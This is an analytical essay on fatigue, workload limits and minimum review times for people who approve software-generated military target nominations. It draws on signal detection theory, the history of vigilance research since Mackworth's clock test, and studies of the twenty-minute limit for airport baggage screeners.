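# Reviewer fatigue, workload limits and minimum review time in the approval of military targets

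## What a target reviewer does and how accuracy is measured

Target review is the check that a person makes on a proposed military target before a commander may order an attack on it. The proposed target, called a nomination, is a person, object or place that an analyst or software has put forward. The reviewer approves it, rejects it or asks for more information. For most of the history of air warfare, the number of nominations depended on how many analysts could study photographs and video. Software now finds possible targets in drone and satellite feeds far faster than analysts can, so one reviewer may work through a long queue for many hours with little time for each nomination.

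The US defence secretary has answered worries about the military's use of AI by saying that humans make the decisions, CNN's Lyngaas (2026) reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. How much the approval adds depends on how often the reviewer notices a bad nomination. Psychologists have studied that ability in other kinds of checking since Norman Mackworth's clock test for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s.

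Three kinds of rule might help a reviewer notice more. A limit on continuous work requires the reviewer to take a break or go home after a set time. A queue limit caps how many nominations may wait for one reviewer, or be sent to them, in a given period. A dwell-time floor is a rule or software lock that prevents a decision until the reviewer has had an item for a set time. Dwell time, the time a reviewer spends on one item, has drawn the most attention because of press reports that Israeli officers gave some targets about twenty seconds each. Airports, laboratories and hospitals already apply similar limits to people who look for rare faults. All three have a drawback in war, where the side that decides faster has an advantage.

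### From sensor data to a strike

US targeting doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out, has a slow route and a fast one. The slow route, deliberate targeting, is for targets that planners already know about. An analyst who identifies a possible target opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, legal and operational information on it, and once the folder meets a set standard the entry moves to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet a candidate if the commander sees a high risk that analysts have mistaken what it is, or if it may have civilian as well as military uses. A validation board checks that each candidate fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Subordinate commanders choose from the validated targets for a coming period, and the overall commander approves the resulting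 list, refuses it or approves it with changes. (Doctrine uses "nomination" both for the first entry in this process and for the late choice from validated targets. Here the word covers a proposal at any point before approval.)

Dynamic targeting is the fast process for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, staff classify each detection as a potential target, not a target, or unknown. They discard non-targets or enter them on the no-strike list, and keep looking if a detection remains unknown. The fix step confirms identity and location. The target step includes both the legal check and the decision to attack. If a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the approval process may be much shorter.

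Software shortens both routes. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) describes how the Pentagon's main targeting platform handles a detection. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video or satellite imagery, and an analyst reviews the label. A user can then select the target, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. The Pentagon's chief digital officer has said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to do the same work. The older process was slow, but it probably put each detection in front of several people, any of whom might have noticed a mistake.

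The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because doing so would strain the intelligence agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. Under their doctrine, a target can go forward without vetting when capacity runs short. A queue limit also addresses the scarcity of reviewers' attention, but it makes the excess targets wait.

A reviewer also needs the power to act on a doubt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes monitoring from intervention. Monitoring means knowing what a system is doing and where the risks lie, while intervention requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop, override or modify an output. The accuracy measures below concern monitoring, and using them assumes that an objection has some effect. That is only partly true in the US system, where replies from vetting do not restrict a commander's authority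 to attack.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is uncertain. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who supervise AI, with the system's errors as the thing to detect. In target review the thing to detect is a wrong nomination, meaning one that the reviewer should reject. Four outcomes are possible:

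- a hit: the reviewer stops a wrong nomination;
- a miss: the reviewer approves a wrong nomination;
- a false alarm: the reviewer stops a sound nomination;
- a correct rejection, in the theory's awkward phrase: the reviewer approves a sound nomination, having correctly found no fault in it.

Signal detection theory assumes that each nomination gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong nominations produce more such evidence on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound nominations look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects when the evidence passes a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard the separation of sensitivity from the response criterion as the theory's main contribution to psychology. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the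 averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell wrong nominations from sound ones. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point halfway between the two averages. It is positive when the reviewer needs more evidence than that to object.

If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, two formulas give the results:

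- share of wrong nominations stopped: H = Φ(d'/2 − c)
- share of sound nominations stopped: F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. With z as the inverse of Φ, d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Whether a reviewer's criterion is called lax or strict depends on which event counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive recommendations from AI, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Under that labelling, a person who approves everything has a lax criterion. If wrong nominations are the signal, the same person has an extremely strict criterion, because they would report a fault only on very strong evidence. A "strict" reviewer here is reluctant to object, and so is lenient towards the nominations.

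### A thousand nominations

Suppose software sends a reviewer 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. With d' = 2 and a neutral criterion, the hit rate H is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate F is Φ(−1), or 16%. The reviewer stops 84 of the wrong nominations and 143 of the 900 sound ones. The reviewer could then become more reluctant to object, which moves the criterion up by 0.5, or become worse at telling wrong nominations from sound ones, which lowers d' to 1.5 and leaves the criterion neutral.

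| Reviewer | Wrong, stopped | Wrong, approved | Sound, stopped | Sound, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 |
| d' = 2, c = 0.5 (more reluctant) | 69 | 31 | 60 | 840 |
| d' = 1.5, c = 0 (less sensitive) | 77 | 23 | 204 | 696 |

Reluctance to stop nominations and lost sensitivity both let more wrong targets through. Reluctance cuts the number of wrong nominations the reviewer catches from 84 to 69, and lost sensitivity cuts it to 77, so an auditor who counted only those catches could not tell which had occurred. The auditor would also need to count the sound nominations the reviewer stopped, which fall from 143 to 60 with reluctance but rise to 204 with lost sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same criticism of decades of research on attention, much of which recorded only detections.

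Reluctant and less sensitive reviewers also need different remedies. The reluctant reviewer can still tell wrong nominations from sound ones as well as before, so instructions, feedback or a change in what happens to people who object could bring the number of wrong nominations caught back to 84. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a similar finding from the courts, where the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. A less sensitive reviewer, with d' = 1.5, can also get back to 84 catches by objecting more readily, but will then stop 278 sound nominations instead of 143. Getting back to the first row of the table takes better evidence or better use of it, which might come from rest, clearer imagery or more time. But a minimum review time of, say, thirty seconds would do little for a reviewer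 who already doubts a nomination and expects trouble for saying so.

Commanders have some reason to discourage objections. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire target list ineffective, so that staff must find a different set to get the same result. Scoring reviewers by their share of correct decisions would also discourage objections. In the example, the neutral reviewer makes the right decision 841 times in 1,000, while a reviewer who approves everything is right 900 times. At d' = 2, a reviewer with a criterion near 1.1 scores highest, with about 930 correct decisions, but stops only 46 of the 100 wrong nominations. An organisation that rewarded the share of correct decisions would be training its reviewers to miss more than half of the errors, so that share cannot replace H and F.

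Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can take the form of lost sensitivity, when a reviewer stops opening the folder, or of a strict criterion, when a reviewer reads the folder and has doubts but defers to the software.

### Conditions that change a reviewer's accuracy

Four easily confused conditions recur in the research. Time on task is how long a person has worked at the same check without a break. Fatigue is reduced capacity from lost sleep, long shifts or night work, and a reviewer can already be fatigued at the first nomination of the day. Event rate is the number of items, sound or faulty, that a person must judge per minute or hour. Prevalence is the share of items that the person is looking for, which in target review means the share of nominations that are wrong.

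The lower the prevalence of wrong nominations, the larger the share of objections that are mistaken. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, the neutral reviewer with d' = 2 stops 8 of them and 157 sound ones, so about 95% of the objections are mistaken, compared with 63% when 100 are wrong. Reviewers who learn that most of their objections were mistaken will probably object less. Software that makes fewer errors could therefore leave a reviewer less likely to catch each of the errors that remain.

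*Time on task* produces the vigilance decrement, in which a person watching for rare events detects fewer of them or responds more slowly. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press written with tank crews in mind, attributes much of the decrement to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because observers learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to fall only when signals are faint, events come quickly or the task loads memory. Stanislaw and Todorov report the same pattern in factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items late in a shift, usually because their criterion has changed. Either effect could occur in target review. A reviewer who quickly compares several sources against a folder works under conditions similar to those that reduce sensitivity, though results from experiments with flashes and tones may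 not carry over fully.

### Limits of the measure

Calculating d' for real target reviewers would be difficult because someone would have to know which nominations were wrong, including those that the reviewer rejected and nobody attacked. Reviewers who rarely object pose another problem, which Skinner and Giesbrecht describe for laboratory tasks. If false alarms start near zero, they cannot fall further, so a stricter criterion looks the same as lost sensitivity. The equal-spread assumption is also doubtful, because wrong nominations are a mixed group (a mistaken identity, an out-of-date location, a school beside a barracks) and the evidence about them may vary more than the evidence about correct ones. If it does, d' changes with the reviewer's readiness to object. Exercises in which the organisers plant known errors would solve part of the problem.

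Measuring accuracy with planted errors would still require a standard for what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that anyone measuring the detection of unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. A nomination that names the wrong man is wrong on any standard, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A score for detecting excessive harm therefore measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

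Requests for more information also need separate handling, because the basic theory allows only two answers. Stanislaw and Todorov describe rating tasks, in which people give graded answers and each boundary between neighbouring grades is a separate criterion. A reviewer who can approve, ask or reject would then have two criteria, one for asking and a higher one for rejecting. The example above counts both asking and rejecting as stopping a nomination. In practice, pressure can affect them differently, because a request takes time that a rejection does not. A reviewer with a full queue may stop asking well before they stop rejecting.

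## Mackworth's clock and seventy-five years of vigilance experiments

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar observers kept missing German submarines. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, the observers often had to watch a radar scope without a break for the small blip of a U-boat. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they were well trained and had an obvious reason to try hard, but missed more blips the longer they watched. One of Mackworth's first reports to the RAF's Coastal Command that year, written with Kenneth Craik, was about the best length for a radar watch, so vigilance research began with a question about a limit on continuous work.

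### The clock test

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe how Mackworth studied the observers' working conditions and then copied them in a laboratory. A pointer like a clock hand moved round a plain white background, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report each double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve double jumps per half-hour, while other accounts give twelve in twenty minutes. Both would be right if the twelve came in the first twenty minutes of each half-hour, with none in the last ten. A full watch lasted two hours, or about 7,000 steps, of which at most one in a hundred was a double jump. The observer could not slow the pointer down or look again at a jump that had passed.

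Detections fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch. Mackworth then tested ways to prevent this decline. Some observers worked two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them, and others received a telephone call after an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a break, a call or feedback on performance could each reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The caller told the observer to try harder, but since urging had no effect on its own, the interruption probably made the difference. Amphetamines also helped for a while.

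Telling reviewers to take particular care is the cheapest remedy an army could adopt, and the clock test gives no support for it.

### How quickly detection falls

Mackworth's curve came from one task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a report for the US Navy, pooled 37 studies from 1950 to 1971 to test whether it held more widely. In all of them, people watched for one simple visual signal in a known place. Plotted together, the results showed no pattern until Teichner grouped the studies by how many signals people detected at the start. In the grouped results, the average loss in detection was about 10 percentage points. Half of that loss came within 15 minutes, nearly all of it within 35 minutes, and the rest within an hour. In a 1974 paper, he put the end of the decline at between 20 and 35 minutes.

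Teichner trusted these figures less than the people who now cite them. Few of the studies had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so he took the best score in the first 30 minutes as the starting level. A best score is partly luck, so this would exaggerate the later decline, though any decline before the first measurement would understate it. The losses also varied widely around the average, and about half the studies found a loss of less than 10 points. The largest losses came from tasks that kept the eyes moving. The worst of these used a clock hand that swept round continuously, and Teichner left it out of the main analysis because its losses were much larger than the others. Only two usable sets of data came from simulated radar, and neither showed a decline.

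Individuals seldom follow the smooth curve either. Hemmerich, Luna and their co-authors note that it usually describes groups and fits one person's performance poorly, because that performance fluctuates. So a commander could not assume that a reviewer is fresh after 14 minutes and tired after 36.

How soon people start missing signals also depends on the task. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a test in which images appear one after another, nine in ten of them for 0.8 seconds and the rest for 1.12 seconds. People who have to spot the longer ones begin to miss them within three minutes. When Harry Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, detections fell from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but their observers missed many signals throughout.

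Adams's result bears on any limit to continuous work, because a break can only restore performance that has declined with time on task. Suppose reviewers' detection rate fell along Teichner's average curve, by 5 points at 15 minutes and 10 points at 35 minutes, then stayed level. Over two hours without a break, they would stop an average of 8.6 fewer wrong nominations in every 100 than a fresh reviewer would. With a break every half-hour that restored them completely, they would stop 4.7 fewer, so the breaks would let them catch about four more in every 100. The neutral reviewer with a d' of 2 in the earlier example misses 16 in 100 even when fresh, and rest would not reduce those misses. Breaks might help more when signals move, and would help very little in a task like Adams's.

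### A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity

Until the early 1960s most researchers recorded only detections, so they could not tell whether observers had become less sensitive to signals or had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent raised the question at a symposium in 1961. Other researchers had noticed that false reports fell during a watch along with correct ones, which suggested that observers were requiring more evidence. The idea was unfamiliar enough to confuse one participant, who described observers making more detections and fewer false reports with practice, and supposed that their criterion had become stricter. Broadbent explained at the blackboard that this pattern meant better sensitivity.

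Two papers in 1963 disagreed about whether sensitivity falls during a watch. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that it stayed the same while the criterion became stricter. (Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not fall in this experiment, which makes it a strange basis for explaining the fall.) Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch the continuously sweeping clock hand for pauses of a fraction of a second, and found that sensitivity fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, in which observers had to choose where the signal was and so could not decline to report one.

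Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds. After every flash, observers had to say whether it was slightly brighter than usual and whether they were sure. Sensitivity still did not fall. They suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks with difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor saw the loss in both easy and hard versions, with d' from 3 down to 1, and the flash task was in the middle of that range.

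The speed of events turned out to be a better explanation. Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity to brighter flashes fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed about thirty further studies, roughly half of them from industry. In almost all of them, observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as time passed. Sensitivity fell much less often, and where the drop was statistically reliable it was about 20 percent.

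### Fast events and comparisons from memory

Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments tested which tasks wear down an observer's sensitivity. He distinguished simultaneous tasks, in which everything the observer needs is present in the item, from successive tasks, in which the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory.

In the first experiment, people listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous task, they had to pick out bursts of noise that contained a faint tone. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and they had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of the sounds. Listeners rated every sound on a four-step confidence scale, which let Parasuraman estimate sensitivity and criterion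 separately. Both hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, almost certainly because listeners had become more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only when listeners had to compare loudness from memory at the fast rate.

The second experiment had the same result with a pair of flashing lights. Sensitivity fell when both lights dimmed together, which the observer could notice only by remembering their usual brightness. It held steady when one light was dimmer than the other, or when a small circle appeared in one of them. Parasuraman's review of earlier studies linked the loss of sensitivity to tasks that combined at least one event every 2.5 seconds with a comparison from memory, though some studies found no loss even under those conditions.

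This neat rule lasted until 1995, when See and colleagues analysed 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions between them. For each condition they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by a measure of the scatter in the scores, so a positive number means a loss. They also separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from cognitive ones, such as a particular digit among other digits. The mean loss over all the conditions was 0.71. The table gives the mean for each kind of task, as Klein and Feltmate reproduce it, with the number of conditions in brackets:

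| Kind of task | Loss with slow events | Loss with fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory signal, simultaneous | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Cognitive signal, simultaneous | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Sensory signal, successive | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Cognitive signal, successive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Parasuraman's rule predicts a loss of sensitivity only for successive tasks with fast events. Yet the largest average loss is for simultaneous tasks with slow events and sensory signals, which meet neither requirement, although that average rests on only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity are much more common than researchers had believed. In their regression, the effect of event rate depended on the kind of task. For sensory signals compared from memory, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, and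 for letters or digits judged at a glance it rose to about 0.5. For the other two kinds of task, it fell slightly as events came faster. The table's entries add up to 136 conditions instead of 138, and weighting them by number of conditions gives a mean of 0.64, so either the overall figure uses a different weighting or one of the numbers is wrong.

### Too few false alarms

Thomson and colleagues later disputed that modern vigilance tasks show a loss of sensitivity. They argued that most of these tasks are so easy, or so short, that people make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion is mistaken for lost sensitivity.

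In a hypothetical watch, an observer's true d' stays at 3 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5 between the first block and the last. Hits fall from 69% to 50%. The true false-alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, but with only 50 non-signals in each block, the observer will most likely make no false alarms in either. The formula cannot use a rate of zero, so the analyst enters a small number such as 1% for both blocks. The estimated d' then falls from 2.8 to 2.3, although the observer's ability to detect the signals has not changed.

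Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by giving people words and asking them to respond to four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For another, some were animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and tempted people into false alarms. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when all responses were counted. When the researchers compared only the targets with the animals without four legs, sensitivity held steady, but people still adopted a stricter criterion.

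Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the older literature. Parasuraman's first experiment, for example, had listeners rate every sound, so its result does not depend on a few false alarms. However, other work found in simulations that A', a common substitute for d', fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity was. Another measure, Az, was largely unaffected. Feltmate and his colleagues had reported a fall in A' from 0.905 to 0.886 during a long attention test, which is small enough that a shift in criterion could explain some or all of it.

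Recent studies avoid the problem by varying how strong the signal is and fitting a curve to each person's responses early and late in the watch. The shape of the curve differs depending on whether the person has become less sensitive, has become more reluctant to report a signal (a stricter criterion) or has stopped attending for stretches at a time. The first study to do this found all three changes. Later studies with the same method have found only the stricter criterion and the lapses of attention to be reliable, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, and a reanalysis of a large data set that had appeared to show a loss of sensitivity found lapses instead. Jerison and Ronald Pickett had made a similar suggestion in 1963, that an observer in effect decides whether to look at the display at all. Klein and Feltmate think a loss of sensitivity should still not be ruled out for every kind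 of watch, and they want someone to repeat the work of Parasuraman and See with methods that cannot create a false loss.

Jerison recalled being advised to solve the false-alarm problem by changing his experiments so that observers would make more false alarms. He resisted, because rare false alarms were part of what made the clock test resemble a real watch. A reviewer who almost never objects is more like Mackworth's observers than the people in the word experiment.

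### Why performance falls

Signal detection theory describes the decline but does not explain it. One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. As Teichner noted, experimenters usually give a short practice session in which signals come much more often than in the real watch, so people start out expecting too many and correct for this as the watch goes on. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. If it is right, the stricter criterion is a sensible adjustment to experience, and a reviewer fresh from an exercise full of planted errors would make the same adjustment on the job.

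Other theories are about effort and attention. Depletion theories hold that sustained discrimination uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. Underload theories blame monotony, and suppose that a bored person's attention drifts to their own thoughts. The opportunity-cost model assumes that nothing runs out. Instead people weigh, mostly without noticing, the value of carrying on against the value of whatever else they could be doing, and they put in less effort as the balance shifts. The theories have different implications for how an employer should arrange the work:

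| Theory | Breaks | Pace | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Help if they are long enough for recovery | Faster or harder work brings a steeper fall | Helps little once the resource has run down |
| Underload and mind wandering | Any change of activity helps, even another task | Slow, repetitive work brings a steeper fall | Interest in the work itself helps |
| Opportunity cost | Help by giving people a chance to do something they value more | Matters only if it changes how worthwhile the work seems | Rewards and consequences help at any point in the watch |

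Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with a simple depletion theory, since talking on the telephone is not rest. In another early experiment, people watched for double jumps while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Thirty-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the loss of detections and the slowing of responses, though thirty seconds seems a short time to restore a depleted resource. Other findings are what a depletion theory predicts. Several experiments have found steeper declines on harder tasks, and sleep loss makes the decline worse, especially on demanding tasks.

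Some evidence also supports the boredom theory. People have done worse on a plain watch than on two tasks at once, and they report more stray thoughts as a watch continues. Making the task more varied or engaging has helped. But boredom does not easily explain why a faster stream of events so often makes performance worse. One recent study found no decline at a medium workload and a clear decline at low and high workloads, which would reconcile the two theories. Hemmerich and colleagues say other work has not always reproduced this result.

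The most informative result for the opportunity-cost model is that rewards improve performance only briefly. If people were simply weighing the value of the task, a reward should work for as long as they expect it. The RAF's observers are a problem for any theory that relies on motivation alone, because they missed submarines even though the reward for spotting one was large. A newer proposal combines the two ideas by suggesting that the brain has a small energy reserve, stored as glycogen, which it uses only when a task seems worth it. Researchers have not yet shown that such a reserve causes the decrement. Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent's old view that no single theory will explain all the findings.

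All three theories predict that breaks help, so the case for limiting continuous work does not depend on which theory is right. Their predictions differ for a queue limit. If depletion is the cause, fewer nominations per hour should protect accuracy, but if boredom is the cause, a limit that leaves a reviewer with an empty screen between rare nominations could make things worse.

### From the clock to the target folder

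A double jump is over in an instant and the machine sets the pace, but a target folder stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline for signals that remain in view. Teichner's report contains similar evidence from tests with a sweeping clock hand, where pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds produced losses close to the ordinary range and shorter pauses produced very large ones. He reasoned that an observer would eventually detect a signal that stayed on indefinitely. On this evidence, a reviewer with the imagery in front of them and enough time need not lose much sensitivity over a shift, and some laboratory results suggest that controlling the pace also helps.

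But that reasoning assumes that the reviewer keeps looking. In a self-paced check, a person whose attention is fading can decide sooner, and the loss would then appear first in dwell time. Alternatively, because people in laboratory watches respond more slowly as time passes, a reviewer late in a shift might spend longer on each folder without reading it any more closely. Experiments in which the machine fixes the pace cannot show which happens. A military organisation could learn something from its own logs by comparing how long reviewers spend on nominations early and late in a session, if it also planted known errors to see whether accuracy changed along with review time.

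The event-rate experiments do not suggest that reviewing targets at twenty seconds each is fast enough to impair vigilance. That pace is three targets a minute, one-fifth of Parasuraman's *slow* rate and far below the one event every 2.5 seconds at which he expected performance to suffer. If twenty seconds is too short, the likelier reason is that nobody can read the evidence in that time, which would be as true of the first nomination of the day as of the hundredth. A minimum review time might help with that problem, but breaks would not.

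Each folder does contain many smaller judgements, and some of them resemble Parasuraman's successive task. An analyst who reads a description of a building, closes it and then studies a video has to compare the two from memory. Showing them side by side makes the comparison simultaneous. This might not preserve much sensitivity over a long session, since See's table fits the original rule so badly, but it is an easy change.

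The stricter criterion seems much more likely to carry over. It appeared at slow and fast event rates, with sounds and with lights. It also appeared when people had to judge every item, as in Parasuraman's first experiment, so it does not depend on observers being able to miss a signal by doing nothing, as they could in the clock test. Reviewers who find few errors will come to expect few, an effect that researchers have studied closely in airport screening. In the earlier example, raising the criterion by 0.5 cut the number of wrong nominations stopped from 84 to 69 in 100, a larger drop than Teichner's average for a whole watch.

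Two laboratory findings suggest what might counteract it. People who first train with frequent signals detect more of them later, even when signals become rare, though the adjustment to experience described above would presumably reduce this benefit. Feedback also reduced Mackworth's decrement. Target reviewers may get very little feedback, because a wrong nomination they approve may never be discovered, and one they reject leads to no strike that could be investigated. Planting errors among the nominations and promptly telling reviewers whether they caught them would provide some.

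Mackworth's observers missed signals during lapses of attention because they did nothing. On a targeting screen that requires a click for each decision, a reviewer who did nothing would stop clearing the queue. But clicking can become a habit, and a lapse then produces a run of approvals. A minimum review time of thirty seconds would slow that run without bringing back the reviewer's attention, which is a reason to combine any minimum with interruptions or breaks.

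It is unclear how far these findings apply to trained professionals, because most of the volunteers had only a few minutes of practice. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found that after several hundred trials the decrement disappeared on tasks that people had learned to do automatically. Wrong nominations probably vary too much for a reviewer to learn to spot them automatically. Peter Hancock argues that the decrement arises largely because experimenters impose a dull watch on people who would not choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Even if Hancock is right, his argument would not exempt target review, because a reviewer working through a queue under orders has not chosen the task either.

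Watching live video is the part of targeting that most resembles Mackworth's clock test. Before a strike, a watcher may have to look at a street or courtyard for a person who should not be there. That person may be visible for a few seconds, at a time the watcher cannot control, and cannot be seen again unless someone replays the recording. The experiments on brief signals therefore apply here with fewer reservations. A watcher who has just spent two hours checking folders may already have undergone much of the decline in detection shown by Teichner's curve.

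## Airport baggage screeners and the twenty-minute limit

European airports already limit how long a person may search for rare threats without a break. Under EU Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, people who check cabin baggage with X-ray or explosive-detection equipment "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo, but only when the flow of images is uninterrupted.

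Screeners at a checkpoint usually spend the ten minutes on another job, such as showing passengers how to prepare their bags or searching a suspicious bag by hand. This is harder where airports have moved screeners to quiet rooms away from the passengers, because staff lose time walking to and from the checkpoint, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre that works with airports. If screeners have nothing else to do in their ten minutes, each X-ray position needs one and a half screeners, whereas forty minutes on and ten off would need one and a quarter. Airports therefore have a practical reason to ask whether twenty minutes is the right limit.

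### The origin of the figure

The twenty-minute limit does not seem to come from research on baggage screening. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) says it probably came from laboratory work on vigilance, citing a 2019 conversation with an airport security expert. The limit was about two decades old by 2019. The studies of professional screeners that she reviews all came after the limit was introduced, the earliest in 2007.

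It was reasonable to base the twenty-minute limit on vigilance research, since most of the decline among Mackworth's observers came in the first half-hour. But a bag stays on the screen and requires a decision, unlike a double jump of the clock hand. The search is also harder, because threats come in many shapes and everyday objects can cover them in the image. In all these respects a target folder is more like a bag than like the clock, so the baggage studies are a better guide to target review than most of the vigilance literature.

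### Longer sessions

Meuter and Lacherez published the first field evidence in 2016, using four months of records from an Australian airport. The X-ray machines there sometimes add a fictional threat to the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it. In sessions of up to thirty minutes, detection held steady when screeners judged fewer than about 5.4 images a minute. At a faster pace, detection began to fall after ten minutes.

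Accounts differ on how far threat detection fell in Meuter and Lacherez's study. Buser gives a drop of two percentage points. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a fall from 94% to 92% after twenty minutes and to 87% after thirty. CASRA describes a two-point drop that then steepened, which would fit both accounts. If the larger figure is right, it is the best evidence there is for a limit somewhere between twenty and thirty minutes on a busy lane. However, Meuter and Lacherez could not measure false alarms, so the screeners may have become worse at seeing threats or merely more reluctant to reject bags.

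An earlier laboratory study suggests that screeners become more reluctant to report threats over time. In 2007 Ghylin and colleagues had professional screeners inspect simulated bags for four hours. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, while estimated sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell bags with threats from bags without them, stayed about the same.

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports the most direct test of the EU rule. According to CASRA, the experiment took place at Oslo Airport when the airport was introducing remote screening. Seventy-one professional screeners judged simulated X-ray images for an hour, with at most twelve seconds for each image. One group took a ten-minute break after every twenty minutes, as the rule requires, and the other worked without a break. Everyone did the test twice, three to five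 weeks apart, once with a prohibited item in half of the bags and once with one in an eighth.

Neither group got worse over the hour. The hit rate did not change reliably, and the breaks made no difference to hits, false alarms or sensitivity. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first twenty minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up or getting used to the simulator, and then stayed level. The screeners also judged most kinds of bag faster as the hour went on. The only clear benefit of the breaks was that screeners who took them reported less distress, though it was low in both groups, averaging 1.4 with breaks and 1.7 without on a scale from 1 to 5. In a separate experiment with students, Chavaillaz and colleagues also found no difference in accuracy between fixed breaks of five or ten minutes and breaks that people took when they liked.

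The Oslo result warrants caution because the screeners knew they were being tested, faced no consequences for missing a gun, and did the long session only twice. The researchers also acknowledge that 71 people were too few to detect a drop of two percentage points, the smaller of the two estimates of the drop Meuter and Lacherez found.

Buser and colleagues therefore ran an eighteen-week trial at a working airport. They randomly assigned screeners in a remote room to either the usual twenty-minute limit or sessions of up to an hour, which screeners could end early if they felt tired. The national aviation authorities allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped if security suffered. The table compares the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Its detection figures come from threat images that the machines projected into X-rays of real passengers'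 bags.

| | Sessions of up to 60 minutes | Twenty-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Projected threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The similarity between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Individual detection rates varied so much that the data are consistent with a true gap of about four points in either direction. The long sessions also averaged only 35 minutes, so more than half of that time fell within the first twenty minutes, when both groups were doing the same thing.

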